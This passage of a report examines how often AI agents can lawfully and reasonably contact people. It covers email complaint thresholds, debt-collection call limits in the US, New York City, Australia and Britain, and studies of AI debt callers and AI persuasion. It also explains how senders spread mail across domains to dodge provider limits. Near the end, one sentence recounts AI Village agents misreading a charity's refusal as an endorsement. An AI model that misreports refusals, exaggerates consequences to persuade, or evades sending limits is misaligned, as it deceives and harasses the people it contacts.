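The rules on abandoned calls also had the side effect of limiting how fast a human call centre could dial, because dialling faster than staff could answer produced more silent calls. An AI caller can speak to everyone who picks up, so it could comply with these rules while ringing far more people, and ringing them more often, than a human team could.

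Limits on texts are less settled because American courts disagree about whether a text is a call. An agent that texts people in the United States should therefore keep to the same hours as one that phones them.

### Complaint rates and mailbox providers

Most places have no comparable legal limit on how often someone can send email, but mailbox providers set their own conditions for delivery. In its guidelines, Google tells anyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to keep their complaint rate, the share of delivered messages that recipients report as spam, below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Google may send mail from a domain with a higher rate to spam folders or reject it. Yahoo uses the same 0.3% ceiling.

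Google also has extra rules for bulk senders, defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Their marketing emails must let people unsubscribe with one click, and the sender must act on the request within two days. This also helps senders, because an annoyed recipient who can leave with one click has less need for the spam button, and unsubscribing doesn't count as a complaint. After the DanChurchAid reminder, 3.7% of people had unsubscribed. If a tenth of them had reported spam instead, 0.37% of the people on the charity's list would have complained.

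The complaint rate counts messages rather than people, so a long sequence can hide how many recipients complained. Suppose an agent delivers 10,000 emails to Gmail users in a day. Ten complaints make the rate 0.1%, and 30 make it 0.3%, which can be enough to get a campaign into trouble. If the agent writes once to each of 10,000 people, 30 complaints mean that 0.3% of them complained. If it writes five times to each of 2,000 people, the same 30 complaints could come from 1.5% of them. Most people will report a sender only once, so extra messages to those who don't complain lower the rate.

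A low complaint rate can also mean that few people saw the messages. Emails that go straight to the spam folder rarely attract complaints, since they are already where a recipient's spam report would send them. A principal who watches only the complaint rate might mistake a delivery problem for a sign that recipients are content.

### Spreading mail over many domains

Mailbox providers judge senders largely by their domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, so senders can get around the limits by spreading their emails across many domains. The sign-maker could register 100 similar domains and have the agent send 100 emails a day from each. The total is still 10,000 a day, but each domain stays well below the 5,000 a day that would make it a bulk sender, so the requirement to offer one-click unsubscribing may never apply.

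Using more domains doesn't reduce the number of complaints. If 30 people complain, their complaints fall on at most 30 domains, each with a complaint rate of at least 1%, while at least 70 domains have none. The sign-maker can abandon the domains that drew complaints, register replacements and continue, without hurting the reputation of the domain that sends invoices to existing customers. Cold-email software automates much of this under names such as "inbox rotation". Anti-spam groups call the practice snowshoe spamming, because a snowshoe spreads a person's weight to keep them from sinking.

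A business may have legitimate reasons to use more than one domain, such as keeping newsletters apart from receipts so that a complaint about one doesn't block the other. Google counts all mail from the same main domain together, so using subdomains doesn't avoid the bulk threshold. Providers can also connect separate domains through shared links, servers or wording, though wording is a weaker clue when a language model writes each email differently.

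Sending follow-ups from several domains makes them harder for recipients to stop. Someone who blocks one address may hear from the same company at another, and an unsubscribe request works only if all the domains share one suppression list. A principal who wants an accurate complaint rate should divide total complaints by the total number of people contacted across all the agent's domains.

### Choosing the number, interval, channel and hour

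Two follow-ups are easy to defend for people who have agreed to something and may have forgotten it. The AdultCan participants answered the second reminder about as readily as the first. A customer who asked the sign-maker for a quote would probably do the same, though requesting a quote is a weaker commitment than joining a trial.

The case for follow-ups is much weaker for a mailing list, where one reminder to past donors may have lost more than it raised, and weaker still for strangers. If each message annoyed its recipient as much as Damgaard and Gravert estimate, the stopping rule in the earlier $200 example would allow only the first message. Even at a fifth of that estimate, it would allow only two. One follow-up is therefore a sensible maximum for a stranger with a clear reason to be interested, and none is better for other strangers.

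Before adding a message, the principal can try improving the existing one. In two British trials, Hallsworth, Berry and colleagues (2015) reduced missed appointments by rewording a single text to mention what a missed appointment costs (*Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments*). Patients received no extra messages. The shorter postal questionnaire also drew more responses without adding to anyone's burden.

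A week is a reasonable default interval between messages. Most people who are going to answer an email do so within a few days, so waiting a week loses few replies and gives a busy recipient time to act. Longer gaps suit later messages. If there is a deadline or an appointment, its date should determine the timing. Whatever the interval, the number of follow-ups still needs a limit.

The language app Duolingo controls both the number and the spacing of its reminders. According to Behavioral Scientist, it reminds people to practise 23.5 hours after their last lesson, a timing that increased daily users by 5% in a randomised test. After five days without practice, it tells them, "These reminders don't seem to be working. We'll stop sending them for now." It then writes far less often or waits for them to return. People don't have to ask for fewer reminders, because the app responds to their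 inactivity alone.

When two channels work equally well, the less intrusive one is the better choice. The review of appointment reminders found no clear difference between texts and reminders by post or phone. In the Heart trial, where the second reminder was a phone call, 69% of the people who hadn't yet responded did so in the first round, compared with 43% and 38% in later rounds. AdultCan's texts and emails drew responses from 36% to 50% at the same stage. A phone call is also harder to ignore or refuse, so an agent shouldn't switch to the phone just because an email went unanswered.

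No day of the week is reliably best. In *The Effects of Tracking Responses and the Day of Mailing*, researchers posted surveys to doctors on a Monday or a Friday. In the first trial, the response rate was 56% for Friday and 41% for Monday. Monday did slightly better in the second trial, and the two days were almost tied in the third. An agent that tests many sending times on a small list will often pick one that did best only by chance.

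Since the evidence doesn't favour a particular time, the principal can choose hours that suit the recipient. France's weekday hours also satisfy the Florida and US federal limits, so they are a safe default for calls and texts. Emails can keep to the same hours, because many people's phones sound an alert for each one. An agent that works through the night should hold its drafts until the recipient's morning, and an agent that lacks the recipient's time zone should get it before calling.

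## Chasing debts

A creditor who gives up may lose the money owed, while a sales agent loses little by giving up after two unanswered emails. Debt collectors have therefore always persisted longer than most other senders, and regulators have set unusually detailed limits on how often they can contact people. These limits differ mainly in whether they cover only phone calls or every kind of message, and whether they apply to each debt or to each debtor.

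Debt collection also provides the best measurements of how well automated chasing works. In the largest study, AI callers collected less money than human callers, even when they kept calling for a year. The AI callers date from 2021 and 2022, and newer ones may do better.

### Seven calls and seven days

In the United States, Regulation F limits how often collectors can phone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, wrote it for companies that collect consumer debts for others and for many that buy old debts. It would not cover a sign-maker chasing a café's invoice, both because the money is owed to the sign-maker itself and because the café is a business.

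CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* bans debt collectors from phoning someone repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them. Because intent is hard to prove, it also sets two limits on calls. The rule presumes that a collector complies if it calls a person about a particular debt no more than seven times in seven consecutive days, and does not call within seven days after a phone conversation about that debt, counting the day of the conversation as the first. If the collector exceeds either limit, the rule presumes a violation.

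Either side can rebut the presumption. The official comments list facts that count against a collector that stayed within the limits, such as two unanswered calls within five minutes, seven calls in one day, or abusive language in an earlier call. It also matters if the debtor had already denied owing the money or asked for no more contact. Under the comments, a collector is taken to intend the natural consequences of its actions, so it would struggle to argue that its software has no intentions.

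A collector that exceeded the call limits can argue that the extra call answered the debtor's question, was part of an active lawsuit or met a legal duty. It can also argue that the call gave the debtor urgent news that could help them avoid a loss the collector doesn't control, such as a late fee the creditor will add tomorrow. A discount that "expires tomorrow" doesn't justify the call if the collector could have offered it again later in the month.

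An unanswered call counts towards the seven-call limit if the phone rings or the call reaches voicemail, but not if the line is busy. Texts and emails don't count. Calls that the debtor has agreed to don't count either, for up to seven days or until the next conversation. In one of the CFPB's examples, a debtor emails on a Thursday that the collector can call to discuss repayment. The collector makes eight unanswered calls between the following Monday and Wednesday, and none of them counts. An agent that reads replies will often find messages like this one, and it would do better to treat them as permission for one conversation than for a burst of calls.

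The limits give little protection to people who owe nothing. A collector trying to find a debtor can make seven unanswered calls in a week to a neighbour or relative and still be presumed compliant. If the collector learns that it has been ringing a stranger's number by mistake, those calls no longer count towards the limit for the debtor.

### A fortnight with two debts

Suppose a woman in New York City owes money on a hospital bill and a credit card, and the same collector has both debts. The collector's agent plans to call her once a day about each debt, starting on Monday 4 January 2027. Under Regulation F, the collector can count an unanswered call towards either debt.

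| Dates in January | What happens | Hospital calls in the last seven days | Card calls in the last seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 4 to Wed 6 | Two unanswered calls a day, one for each debt | 3 | 3 |
| Thu 7 | One unanswered call about the hospital bill, then she answers a second call and discusses only the card | 4 | 4 |
| Fri 8 to Sun 10 | One unanswered call a day about the hospital bill, none about the card | 7 | 4 |
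| Mon 11 to Wed 13 | The same | 7 | 1 |
| Thu 14 to Sun 17 | Card calls resume, so two unanswered calls a day | 7 | 4 |

(The counts are for the end of each period.)

The debtor gets 22 calls in 14 days, and the law presumes throughout that the collector is complying. If she had never picked up, she could have received 28. If she had also mentioned the hospital bill on Thursday, the collector would have had to stop calling about both debts until the 14th, and the total would have been 16. Either the debtor or the collector can raise a debt, so a debtor can get a week without calls by mentioning every debt in one conversation, though few will know this.

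The number of calls a collector can make grows with the number of debts. In the CFPB's own example, a collector pursuing one person for three debts makes 21 unanswered calls in a week and is still presumed to comply. Student loans are an exception, because loans that were under a single account number count as one debt.

For an automated agent, a limit on calls per person would track the demand on the recipient's attention much better than a limit per debt. Counting by debt has some justification, because a conversation about a credit card doesn't settle a hospital bill, and a collector with several debts to discuss has more to talk about. But when a call goes unanswered, no debt is discussed, and the interruption is the same whichever debt the collector assigns it to.

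### Adding emails and texts

An agent that stays within the limit on calls may still be harassing a debtor if it also emails her. The comments to Regulation F describe a collector that makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several unsolicited emails. Under the comments, the calls and emails together are likely to be harassment, even though the calls are within the limit and the example assumes that the emails alone would be lawful. The same is true of a collector that only texts, but does so many times a day for several days without a reply.

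These conclusions rest on a general ban on conduct whose natural consequence is to "harass, oppress, or abuse" someone. The ban covers every channel and sets no numerical limit. An agent that treats the seven calls as an allowance, then adds texts and emails because they have no numerical limit, could break the law even while its own records show full compliance. The collector needs to count contacts across all channels together, even though the regulation doesn't set a limit for the total.

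### New York City's three contacts

From 1 January 2027, New York City will limit debt collectors to three contacts per account in any seven days, counting phone calls, texts and emails together. Consumer Finance Monitor's *NYC's SHIELD Debt Collection Rule* (2026) explains that attempted contacts count toward the limit, and that the rule applies to collectors in other states when they contact consumers in the city. Mailed letters are exempt, according to Orrick's *New York City releases debt collection rule FAQs* (2026).

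The number is a fixed limit, not a presumption the collector can argue against. If the consumer responds, the collector must also stop contacting them for the rest of the seven days, with some exceptions (Orrick, *New York City adopts expanded debt collection rule effective Sept. 1*, 2026). The rule covers original creditors once they begin debt collection procedures, such as by pursuing a balance after they have stopped sending regular bills.

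Under the city's limit, the woman with two debts could receive at most six contacts a week, or 12 in the fortnight, including emails. She could receive 22 phone calls and an unstated number of emails in the same fortnight under the federal regulation.

But the city's older limit may have protected her better. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York City Releases Compliance Resources Ahead of September 1 Effective Date* (2026) notes that the city had long allowed only two contacts a week per consumer. The limit therefore rises from two contacts a week to six for someone with two debts, and to fifteen for someone with five. (Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) says the older rules had no clear numerical cap, which is hard to reconcile with a two-contact limit.) The new rule is stricter in other ways. If a consumer disputes a debt, a third-party collector or debt buyer must produce supporting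 documents within 60 days or stop collecting for good.

The rule was due to take effect on 1 September 2026. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) postponed it to give itself time to answer questions and companies time to change their operations, according to its *Amendment of Debt Collectors Rule Effective Date* (2026). DCWP has also adopted amendments to clarify what the rule covers.

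AI laws have added little on this point. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state later postponed, dealt with consequential decisions such as whether to grant someone a loan, but set no limit on how often a lender's software may contact borrowers about repayment.

### Australia and Britain

A joint guideline from Australia's competition and financial regulators recommends that collectors contact a debtor no more than three times a week and ten times a month, and only when necessary. Phone calls should fall between 7.30 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends. The guideline is not law, but Australian consumer law bans undue harassment in collecting debts, and a collector that ignores the guideline takes a legal risk.

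The guideline's figures count only successful contacts, not failed attempts. That suits a human collector who tries a few times and moves on to the next file. An automated dialler could ring someone forty times in a month, reach them twice, and use only a fifth of the monthly figure.

Britain sets no numerical limit on how often creditors may contact debtors. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer credit, bars firms from contacting customers at unreasonable times. In England and Wales, a debtor who goes to a debt adviser may qualify for a "breathing space" of 60 days, during which creditors cannot chase the debts it covers.

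| Place | Limit | Counted per | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Seven calls in seven days, and none for seven days after a conversation | Debt | Calls that connect, answered or not |
| New York City, from January 2027 | Three contacts in seven days | Account | Calls, texts and emails, including attempts |
| Australia | Three contacts a week and ten a month (guidance) | Debtor | Contacts that reach the debtor |
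| Britain | No number | – | The whole course of conduct |

Nutun's AI collector Zoey made an estimated 22 calls per account in one month. Collectors in the United States can make about 30 calls a month about one debt, at one a day, while New York's limit is equivalent to about 13 contacts a month. Zoey's campaign would therefore be within the US limit but well over New York's.

### Two English cases

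Britain has no numerical limit on how often a creditor can contact a debtor, but a debtor who feels hounded can sue under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. The Act requires a course of conduct of at least two incidents, and the courts have held that the conduct must be oppressive and serious enough to be a crime. Two Court of Appeal decisions show how this applies to automated systems and to people who do owe money.

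Ferguson v British Gas (2009) concerned Lisa Ferguson, who had left British Gas for another supplier and owed it nothing. For months the company sent her bills and letters threatening to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit agencies. The letters continued despite her repeated complaints. When she sued, British Gas asked the courts to throw out her claim before trial, arguing among other things that a computer had generated the letters, so she should have taken them less seriously than letters from a person.

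The Court of Appeal rejected this because real people had programmed the computer and entered the information, and a threatening letter reads the same to its recipient whoever or whatever produced it. The judges also rejected the idea that a large company could escape responsibility for its debt recovery system's mistakes. The decision establishes that computer-generated letters can be harassment, but the judges did not decide whether these letters were, only that Ferguson had an arguable case.

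A company that uses an AI agent would struggle to distinguish its position from British Gas's. The company chose to use the agent, gave it the debtor's details and could have stopped it, even if the agent chose its own words and timing. If anything, a convincing personal letter is harder to dismiss than an obvious form letter.

Unlike Ferguson, who owed nothing, Amanda Roberts had gone over her agreed borrowing limits. Bank of Scotland then called her 547 times over about a year, although she made it clear when she answered that she did not want to discuss her accounts with the call centre. In Roberts v Bank of Scotland (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld her award of £7,500. It accepted that the bank could contact her about the money, but a debt does not entitle a creditor to bombard the debtor with calls. If a debtor refuses to talk on the phone, the creditor can still write or go to court.

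That was about ten calls a week, fewer than the 14 that Regulation F's presumption would cover for a collector with two debts. But her refusals would have counted against an American collector too, and debtors in the United States can also require a collector to stop phoning. The main difference is that a British collector cannot conclude that it is safe just by comparing its call log with a set number.

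### AI callers at a Chinese lender

The best evidence on what automated chasing achieves comes from a large Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 22 million overdue debts that entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022.

The AI callers of that period had voices that borrowers could easily recognise as artificial. They sorted each reply into one of seven types and answered from scripts. If a borrower could not pay, the AI might suggest borrowing from family or friends. If a borrower complained that the calls were annoying, the AI ended the conversation because the complaint did not fit any of the seven types.

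The lender's rules created a natural experiment of the kind economists call a regression discontinuity. AI callers permanently kept nearly all debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal outstanding, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff should reflect who was calling.

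The lender also ran a randomised test. Each month it set aside a random tenth of the larger debts. Among borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time, half heard only from human callers, while the other half heard from AI callers on days 2 to 5 and from people after that. The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used AI callers, as a share of the overdue payment.

| Days overdue | Small debts: AI permanently | Larger debts: AI for four days, then people |
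|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points less | 9 points less |
| 5 | – | 12 points less |
| 10 | – | 2 points less |
| 30 | 9 points less | 0.8 points less |
| 360 | 5 points less | 0.7 points less |

In the randomised test, human callers recovered most of the shortfall within days, but 0.7 points remained unrecovered even though people made all the calls for the next 355 days. Borrowers who had first heard from an AI were also slightly more likely to miss later payments. Among those always called by people, 60% missed the next payment. The rate was 2.3 points higher for those who had started with the AI, and still 1.3 points higher by the twelfth payment.

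Choi and colleagues tested whether AI calls damage the relationship with borrowers in a way that human calls don't by looking at other weak starts. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, or from an inexperienced caller, also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. However, those early shortfalls were only 1 or 2 points, compared with 9 for the AI, so the researchers say they cannot rule out that a human caller who did as badly as the AI would have caused the same lasting harm.

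### Promises to a machine

Some of the AI's shortfall came from weaker social pressure. Choi and colleagues found that, on the first call each borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely than a human caller to obtain a promise to pay, and the borrower was 18 points less likely to pay that day. Borrowers who promised a human were 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised the AI, even though human callers also accepted promises to pay the following day.

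This is the closest available evidence on whether people find software easier to refuse than a person, and it suggests that they do. It isn't conclusive, because the borrowers chose whether to promise to repay, and the AI was worse at conversation, with calls about half a minute shorter. Calls from the AI and from people were about equally likely to end within ten seconds, so borrowers were not simply hanging up on the AI.

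Lower pressure is good for the borrower on any one call, but it gives the lender a reason to keep calling. Most of the borrowers who needed only a reminder had paid early. The gap on small debts eventually shrank to about 2 points among borrowers with good credit scores, but among those with poor scores it widened for a month and stayed larger. *Gender Differences in Reactions to Fintech Loan Collection Mechanisms* (Huang, 2024) similarly found that randomly assigned text reminders to 17,545 borrowers reduced late payment. Those who still owe after the reminders mostly cannot pay or don't want to, and they receive the rest of the calls.

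### Two calls a day for a year

The AI callers rang each borrower who still hadn't paid almost twice a day up to day 360, by which time the human callers had mostly cut back their calls. Someone who never paid would have received around 700 calls in a year over a debt of $42 or less, which is more calls than Amanda Roberts received.

This persistence may be why the AI partly caught up with human callers on small debts, where the gap fell from 9 points after a month to 5 after a year. Those 4 points are worth an average of at most about 12 yuan ($1.70) per borrower who fell behind. The gain is relative to less persistent human callers, not to making no calls, but it gives an idea of how little a lender needs to earn before hundreds of extra calls seem worthwhile.

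On the first day of calling, the AI rang each borrower about five times and human callers rang about six times. The lender assigned borrowers to human callers at random, so Choi and colleagues could compare callers who habitually rang more or less often. In the early days, more calls per day did not reliably bring in more money, but borrowers whose callers waited 11 minutes less between calls, on average, paid 1.4 points more that day. Callers who ring back quickly may also be more effective for other reasons. Regulation F treats calls in rapid succession as evidence of harassment, so a dialler that experimented freely to find what works could learn the pattern the regulator warns against.

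Wages also affect which borrowers the AI calls. After about eight months, Choi and colleagues could no longer distinguish the AI's results on small debts from the human callers' once they subtracted the callers' salaries. On larger debts, weighted by the amount overdue, the AI remained worse value. A lender that follows these results will use people for large debts and AI for small ones. The borrowers who owe the least may then get the longest series of calls, because each AI call costs the lender almost nothing.

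### Calling the family

Part of human callers' advantage over the AI came from phoning people other than the borrower. The lender asked borrowers to name two emergency contacts, usually parents or colleagues, who had no legal duty to pay. Before April 2022, human callers were much more likely than the AI to call these contacts on the fourth day. The lender then banned both from calling the contacts in the first few days, and the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Choi and colleagues conclude that calling the contacts is a powerful way to collect.

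*Angry Borrowers* (2021), a study of another Chinese lender, found the opposite. Contacting the social circles of borrowers who had fallen behind made those borrowers 5.9 to 14.3 percentage points more likely to default, apparently in retaliation for the breach of privacy. Both findings can be true if the calls frighten some borrowers into paying quickly and anger others into never paying. The comparison around April 2022 is also a simple before-and-after one, so something else may have changed.

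In *When Less Is More?*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used records of small loans to calculate which collection steps were necessary. Their best strategies used 49% to 60% fewer harsh actions, such as telling borrowers' contacts about the debt. They did not test these strategies on new borrowers, so the reduction is less certain than one measured in a field experiment. The effect on repayment hardly matters to the parents and colleagues who were contacted, since they owed nothing and the lender gained from disturbing them only by embarrassing the borrower.

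### An algorithm that makes fewer calls

Automation can also reduce the number of calls when an algorithm selects whom to call and people make the calls. Zhou (2024), in *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, describes an experiment that began at a Dutch collection agency in June 2020. The agency randomly assigned 7,839 borrowers to two groups. Collection officers decided whom to call in one group, and an algorithm decided in the other. The same team of people made the calls for both groups. The algorithm's selections led to a higher repayment rate with fewer calls.

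The public registration gives no figures for either effect. The agency designed and ran the experiment itself. The experiment was registered more than three years after it ended, so readers cannot check whether the analysis followed a plan made in advance.

*Where's my money?* (van de Geer, Wang and Bhulai, 2018) gives figures from an earlier Dutch trial. A collection agency randomly assigned 921 people with unpaid insurance bills to be called under its usual rules or according to a model that predicted how much one more call would help.

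| | Usual rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Debtors | 466 | 455 |
| Calls made | 1,355 | 1,064 |
| Calls per debtor | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Paid in full | 59% | 63% |
| Average share of the debt recovered | 57% | 65% |

The model cut calls per debtor by about a fifth, mainly by skipping people who would probably pay anyway. The difference in the share who paid in full could easily be chance in a trial of this size, but there is no sign that fewer calls reduced the amount collected. The model called debtors more if they had been in collection for longer or had answered before, so some people may have received more calls than under the usual rules.

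An AI caller would not necessarily bring the same saving. The method in Wang's *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming* ranks debtors by the value of one more call because the agency can make only a limited number of calls each day. With human callers, a call to one debtor uses time that could have gone to another. An AI caller has almost no such limit, so it would keep working down the list for as long as the stopping rule allowed, unless the principal set a daily limit or charged it for each call.

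### How being chased by software feels

Debtors' feelings matter as well as their payments, and *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) found some advantages for AI. In the study, 3,514 people across Europe read the script of a phone call about an unpaid €89.99 bill for headphones. Half read a call with a human representative and half a call with an AI assistant. Both calls ended with an agreement to pay in instalments.

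The clearest difference was in stigma. The researchers estimated that 19% of those who read the human call would feel judged or uncomfortable, compared with 11% for the AI. The human call seemed slightly fairer (90% against 87%) and more empathetic (79% against 75%). People trusted the information equally and were equally willing to pay.

Two of the three authors work for PAIR Finance, a collection company in Berlin, which has an interest in showing that customers accept AI. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the scripts differ in ways that could have produced them. The human representative tells the debtor that "it would have been better if you had contacted us earlier", while the AI at the same point thanks the debtor for being honest. Readers also learned that they had waited ten minutes for the human and ten seconds for the AI. The reproach could explain much of the difference in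 stigma, and a collection company could easily remove it from its human callers' scripts.

The equal willingness to pay seems to contradict the Chinese results, but the Chinese borrowers had to repay real debts, while the European participants only imagined owing money and many may never have dealt with a collector. In both scripts, the debtor made the only call and got what they asked for. The study therefore suggests that people may be comfortable arranging a payment plan with an AI, but it provides no evidence about how they feel when an AI calls them repeatedly.

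### More persuasive agents

A collector using a current language model might get very different results from the scripted callers of 2021. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well such a model persuades people to donate to charity. They gave online participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text chat. Some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject.

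People who talked to the professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large because it persuaded more people to give, and those who did gave more.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to debt than most research on AI persuasion, because it measured what people did with money. It found no correlation between how far AI changed people's attitudes and how far it changed their behaviour. An AI that wins arguments may therefore not be good at getting people to pay, though one that can triple a canvasser's results might be.

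Several differences could still reduce the AI's advantage in collecting debts. The participants had agreed to a paid chat and were giving away money they had just received, whereas debtors often avoid the conversation and may not have the money. The advantage also seems to depend on writing. In the related experiments on political opinions, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than trained debaters. A phone caller cannot speak faster than people can listen, so the advantage should be greater for agents that collect by text or chat.

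Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but lost about 80% of their sales if they began by disclosing that they were AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. These findings could both be right, because a sales call is different from a written argument. A debt agent could resemble either, depending on whether it phones or writes.

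The effect on donations did not last. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A donation can be a single act, but a borrower with a monthly payment has to be willing to pay again next month. The Chinese lender's experience suggests that automated contact could do lasting damage to that willingness. A more fluent agent might avoid the damage or might only hide it for longer.

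More persuasive agents could reduce the number of calls, because a debtor who agrees to a payment plan in the first conversation doesn't need another. But they could also make each contact riskier for the debtor. In the political experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. An agent that exaggerated the consequences of not paying might therefore collect more than an honest one. Even an honest agent could do harm by persuading someone to pay a credit card bill with money they need for rent.

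## Recognising a refusal and stopping

Even a lawful, well-timed sequence should end when the recipient refuses. A stop signal is anything a recipient does to show that contact should end. An agent that reads replies can recognise "please leave me alone" as well as an unsubscribe click or a text saying "STOP". Whether the messages then stop depends on what the law requires, where the system stores the refusal, and whether the agent can override it.

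The table lists the signals from clearest to faintest.

| Stop signal | What the law generally requires | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsubscribe click | Marketing emails must stop, within ten business days in the United States | Stop all marketing at once, on every channel |
| "STOP" in reply to a text | Automated texts of that kind must stop, within ten business days in the United States | The same, with at most one confirmation |
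| "No" in plain language | Marketing must stop in the EU and UK, but in the United States it can depend on the opt-out method the sender chose | Treat it like an unsubscribe click |
| "Not now" | Usually nothing | Write once more at a time the recipient names, or wait to hear from them |
| Complaint | The same as a "no", if it amounts to one | Stop, and pass it to a person |
| Silence | Usually nothing | Stop after one or two follow-ups, or sooner with a stranger |

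### Refusing by email

The American CAN-SPAM Act gives a sender ten business days to act on an opt-out. The sender cannot charge a fee, ask for anything beyond an email address and the recipient's preferences, or require more than a reply or a visit to one web page. The opt-out method must work for at least 30 days after each email. Ten business days is at least two weeks, so an agent that writes every four days could lawfully send three more emails after someone unsubscribes. An agent that checks a suppression list before each message can stop at once.

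This duty covers requests made through the method the email offers. A prospect who overlooks the link and replies "please stop writing to me" has refused just as clearly, but the Act does not plainly require the sender to honour that reply.

In the EU and the UK, the form of a refusal matters much less. Data protection law lets anyone object at any time to the use of their personal data for direct marketing, and the sender cannot weigh the objection against its own interests. A reply or a remark on the phone is enough, without a form or keyword. The sender must point out the right to object no later than its first message. It has up to a month to tell the person what it has done about an objection, but it has no ten-day allowance to go on marketing.

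An objection also covers the research behind the messages. If an agent stops emailing a prospect but keeps reading her website and updating her profile for a later sale, it is still using her data for marketing. It may keep her address on a suppression list, because otherwise it could find her again and start over. This right doesn't cover messages that aren't marketing, so the café owner who owes the sign-maker £900 could use it to stop his offers, but not the reminders about her invoice.

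### Refusing an automated call

American rules on refusing automated calls and texts changed on 25 November 2026. Since 2015, the FCC had let people withdraw consent in any reasonable way, and its 2024 rule expressly barred callers from insisting on a single method (Federal Register, 2024). *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* reports that the new order lets a caller choose one of three methods and ignore refusals that arrive any other way. The methods are a keypress or voice menu during the call, a reply using one of seven set words such as "stop" or "cancel", and a website or phone number. The caller must clearly disclose its choice in the call or text. Callers that choose none must still accept any reasonable refusal.

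Suppose an electricity company's AI caller rings a customer about a late bill and tells her she can opt out on the company's website. She answers, "Please don't ring me again." The AI understands her and may apologise, but the company can lawfully treat her consent as still in force.

The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft of the order, gives the reasons for the change. Businesses had complained that processing unusual refusals by hand was slow and expensive. One commenter said that some people worded their refusals so that software would miss them, and then sued. Both complaints are about software that cannot understand ordinary language. An AI caller that can negotiate a payment plan can also recognise "don't ring me again", so these reasons are weakest for the callers this report is about.

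There is still a good case for a fixed method, because a model will misread some refusals and a keypress is unambiguous. The National Consumer Law Center supported letting callers choose an exclusive method if it was easy and automated. But a principal can offer a keypress and also have a language model act on plain refusals, which takes almost no extra effort.

The order also lets callers apply a refusal to only one category of informational messages (messages that advertise nothing). Under an earlier rule, which the FCC repeatedly postponed and which never took effect, a customer who stopped her bank's payment reminders would have lost its fraud alerts too. Few people want that, and the draft records no opposition to changing it. But an agent can easily add categories. A lender could send payment reminders, account updates and friendly check-ins, and the borrower might have to refuse each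 separately. The FCC expected the burden of extra refusals to be minimal. For marketing, refusing one automated sales call or text withdraws consent to all of them from that caller.

Callers have up to ten business days to act on these refusals. The FCC is considering whether to shorten this period and whether to make callers offer a single way to refuse everything. In a joint letter, the American Bankers Association, the National Consumer Law Center and the collectors' trade group ACA International suggested seven business days. The second round of comments closes on 28 December 2026. A sender may reply to an opt-out with one confirmation text. Gayed (2026) explains in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* that the text is presumed lawful if it goes out within five minutes and contains no marketing.

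### When a debtor refuses

Under the US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a debt collector must stop contacting a consumer who writes that they want no more contact or that they refuse to pay. The request has to be in writing, and an email counts if the collector accepts emails from debtors. After that, the collector may only confirm that it is ending its efforts or give notice of a particular step it may take, such as a lawsuit. The debt remains. The Act generally doesn't bind a business that collects its own debts.

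A collection agent can easily mishandle the words "I refuse to pay." A sales or negotiation model will tend to treat them as an opening position and answer with a discount or a payment plan. When a debtor writes them, they are a legal instruction to stop, so the system should check for them before the agent drafts a reply.

A spoken refusal has less effect, but still has some. ACA International asked the FCC to let collectors insist on written notice before they stop automated calls as well. The FCC declined in its draft order because it was not satisfied that requiring written notice would protect consumers well enough. A debtor can therefore end an AI's calls by pressing a key, if that option is offered, but human collectors may keep calling until the debtor takes a further step.

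### Answers that are not quite a no

"Maybe later" could be a polite refusal or a real invitation to write again. The recipient's wording often shows which. "Try me in September" permits one message in September, but not another if that one goes unanswered. When the recipient gives no date, the agent can reply that it will leave the matter with them, and then stop.

It is better for an agent to treat an unclear answer to a sales message as a refusal. If the recipient was interested, they can write back and the principal has lost little, but if they meant no and the agent continues, they have to refuse again, which many people find unpleasant. With fraud alerts and medical reminders, a mistaken stop could hurt the recipient, so it is worth interrupting them once to ask which messages they want to end.

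An agent also needs to read complaints. It should treat "This is spam" as a refusal, answer "How did you get my number?" honestly without pitching again, and pass a dispute, like the one over the café owner's sign, to a person. Reports made with the spam button are harder to act on. Gmail gives senders a complaint rate but no names, so the agent cannot remove the people who complained, and the principal can only email everyone less often.

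An agent's goal can also distort how it reads an answer, as when the AI Village agents turned a charity's refusal into an endorsement. A separate check whose instructions include no sales target is less likely to make that mistake.

### How refusals get lost

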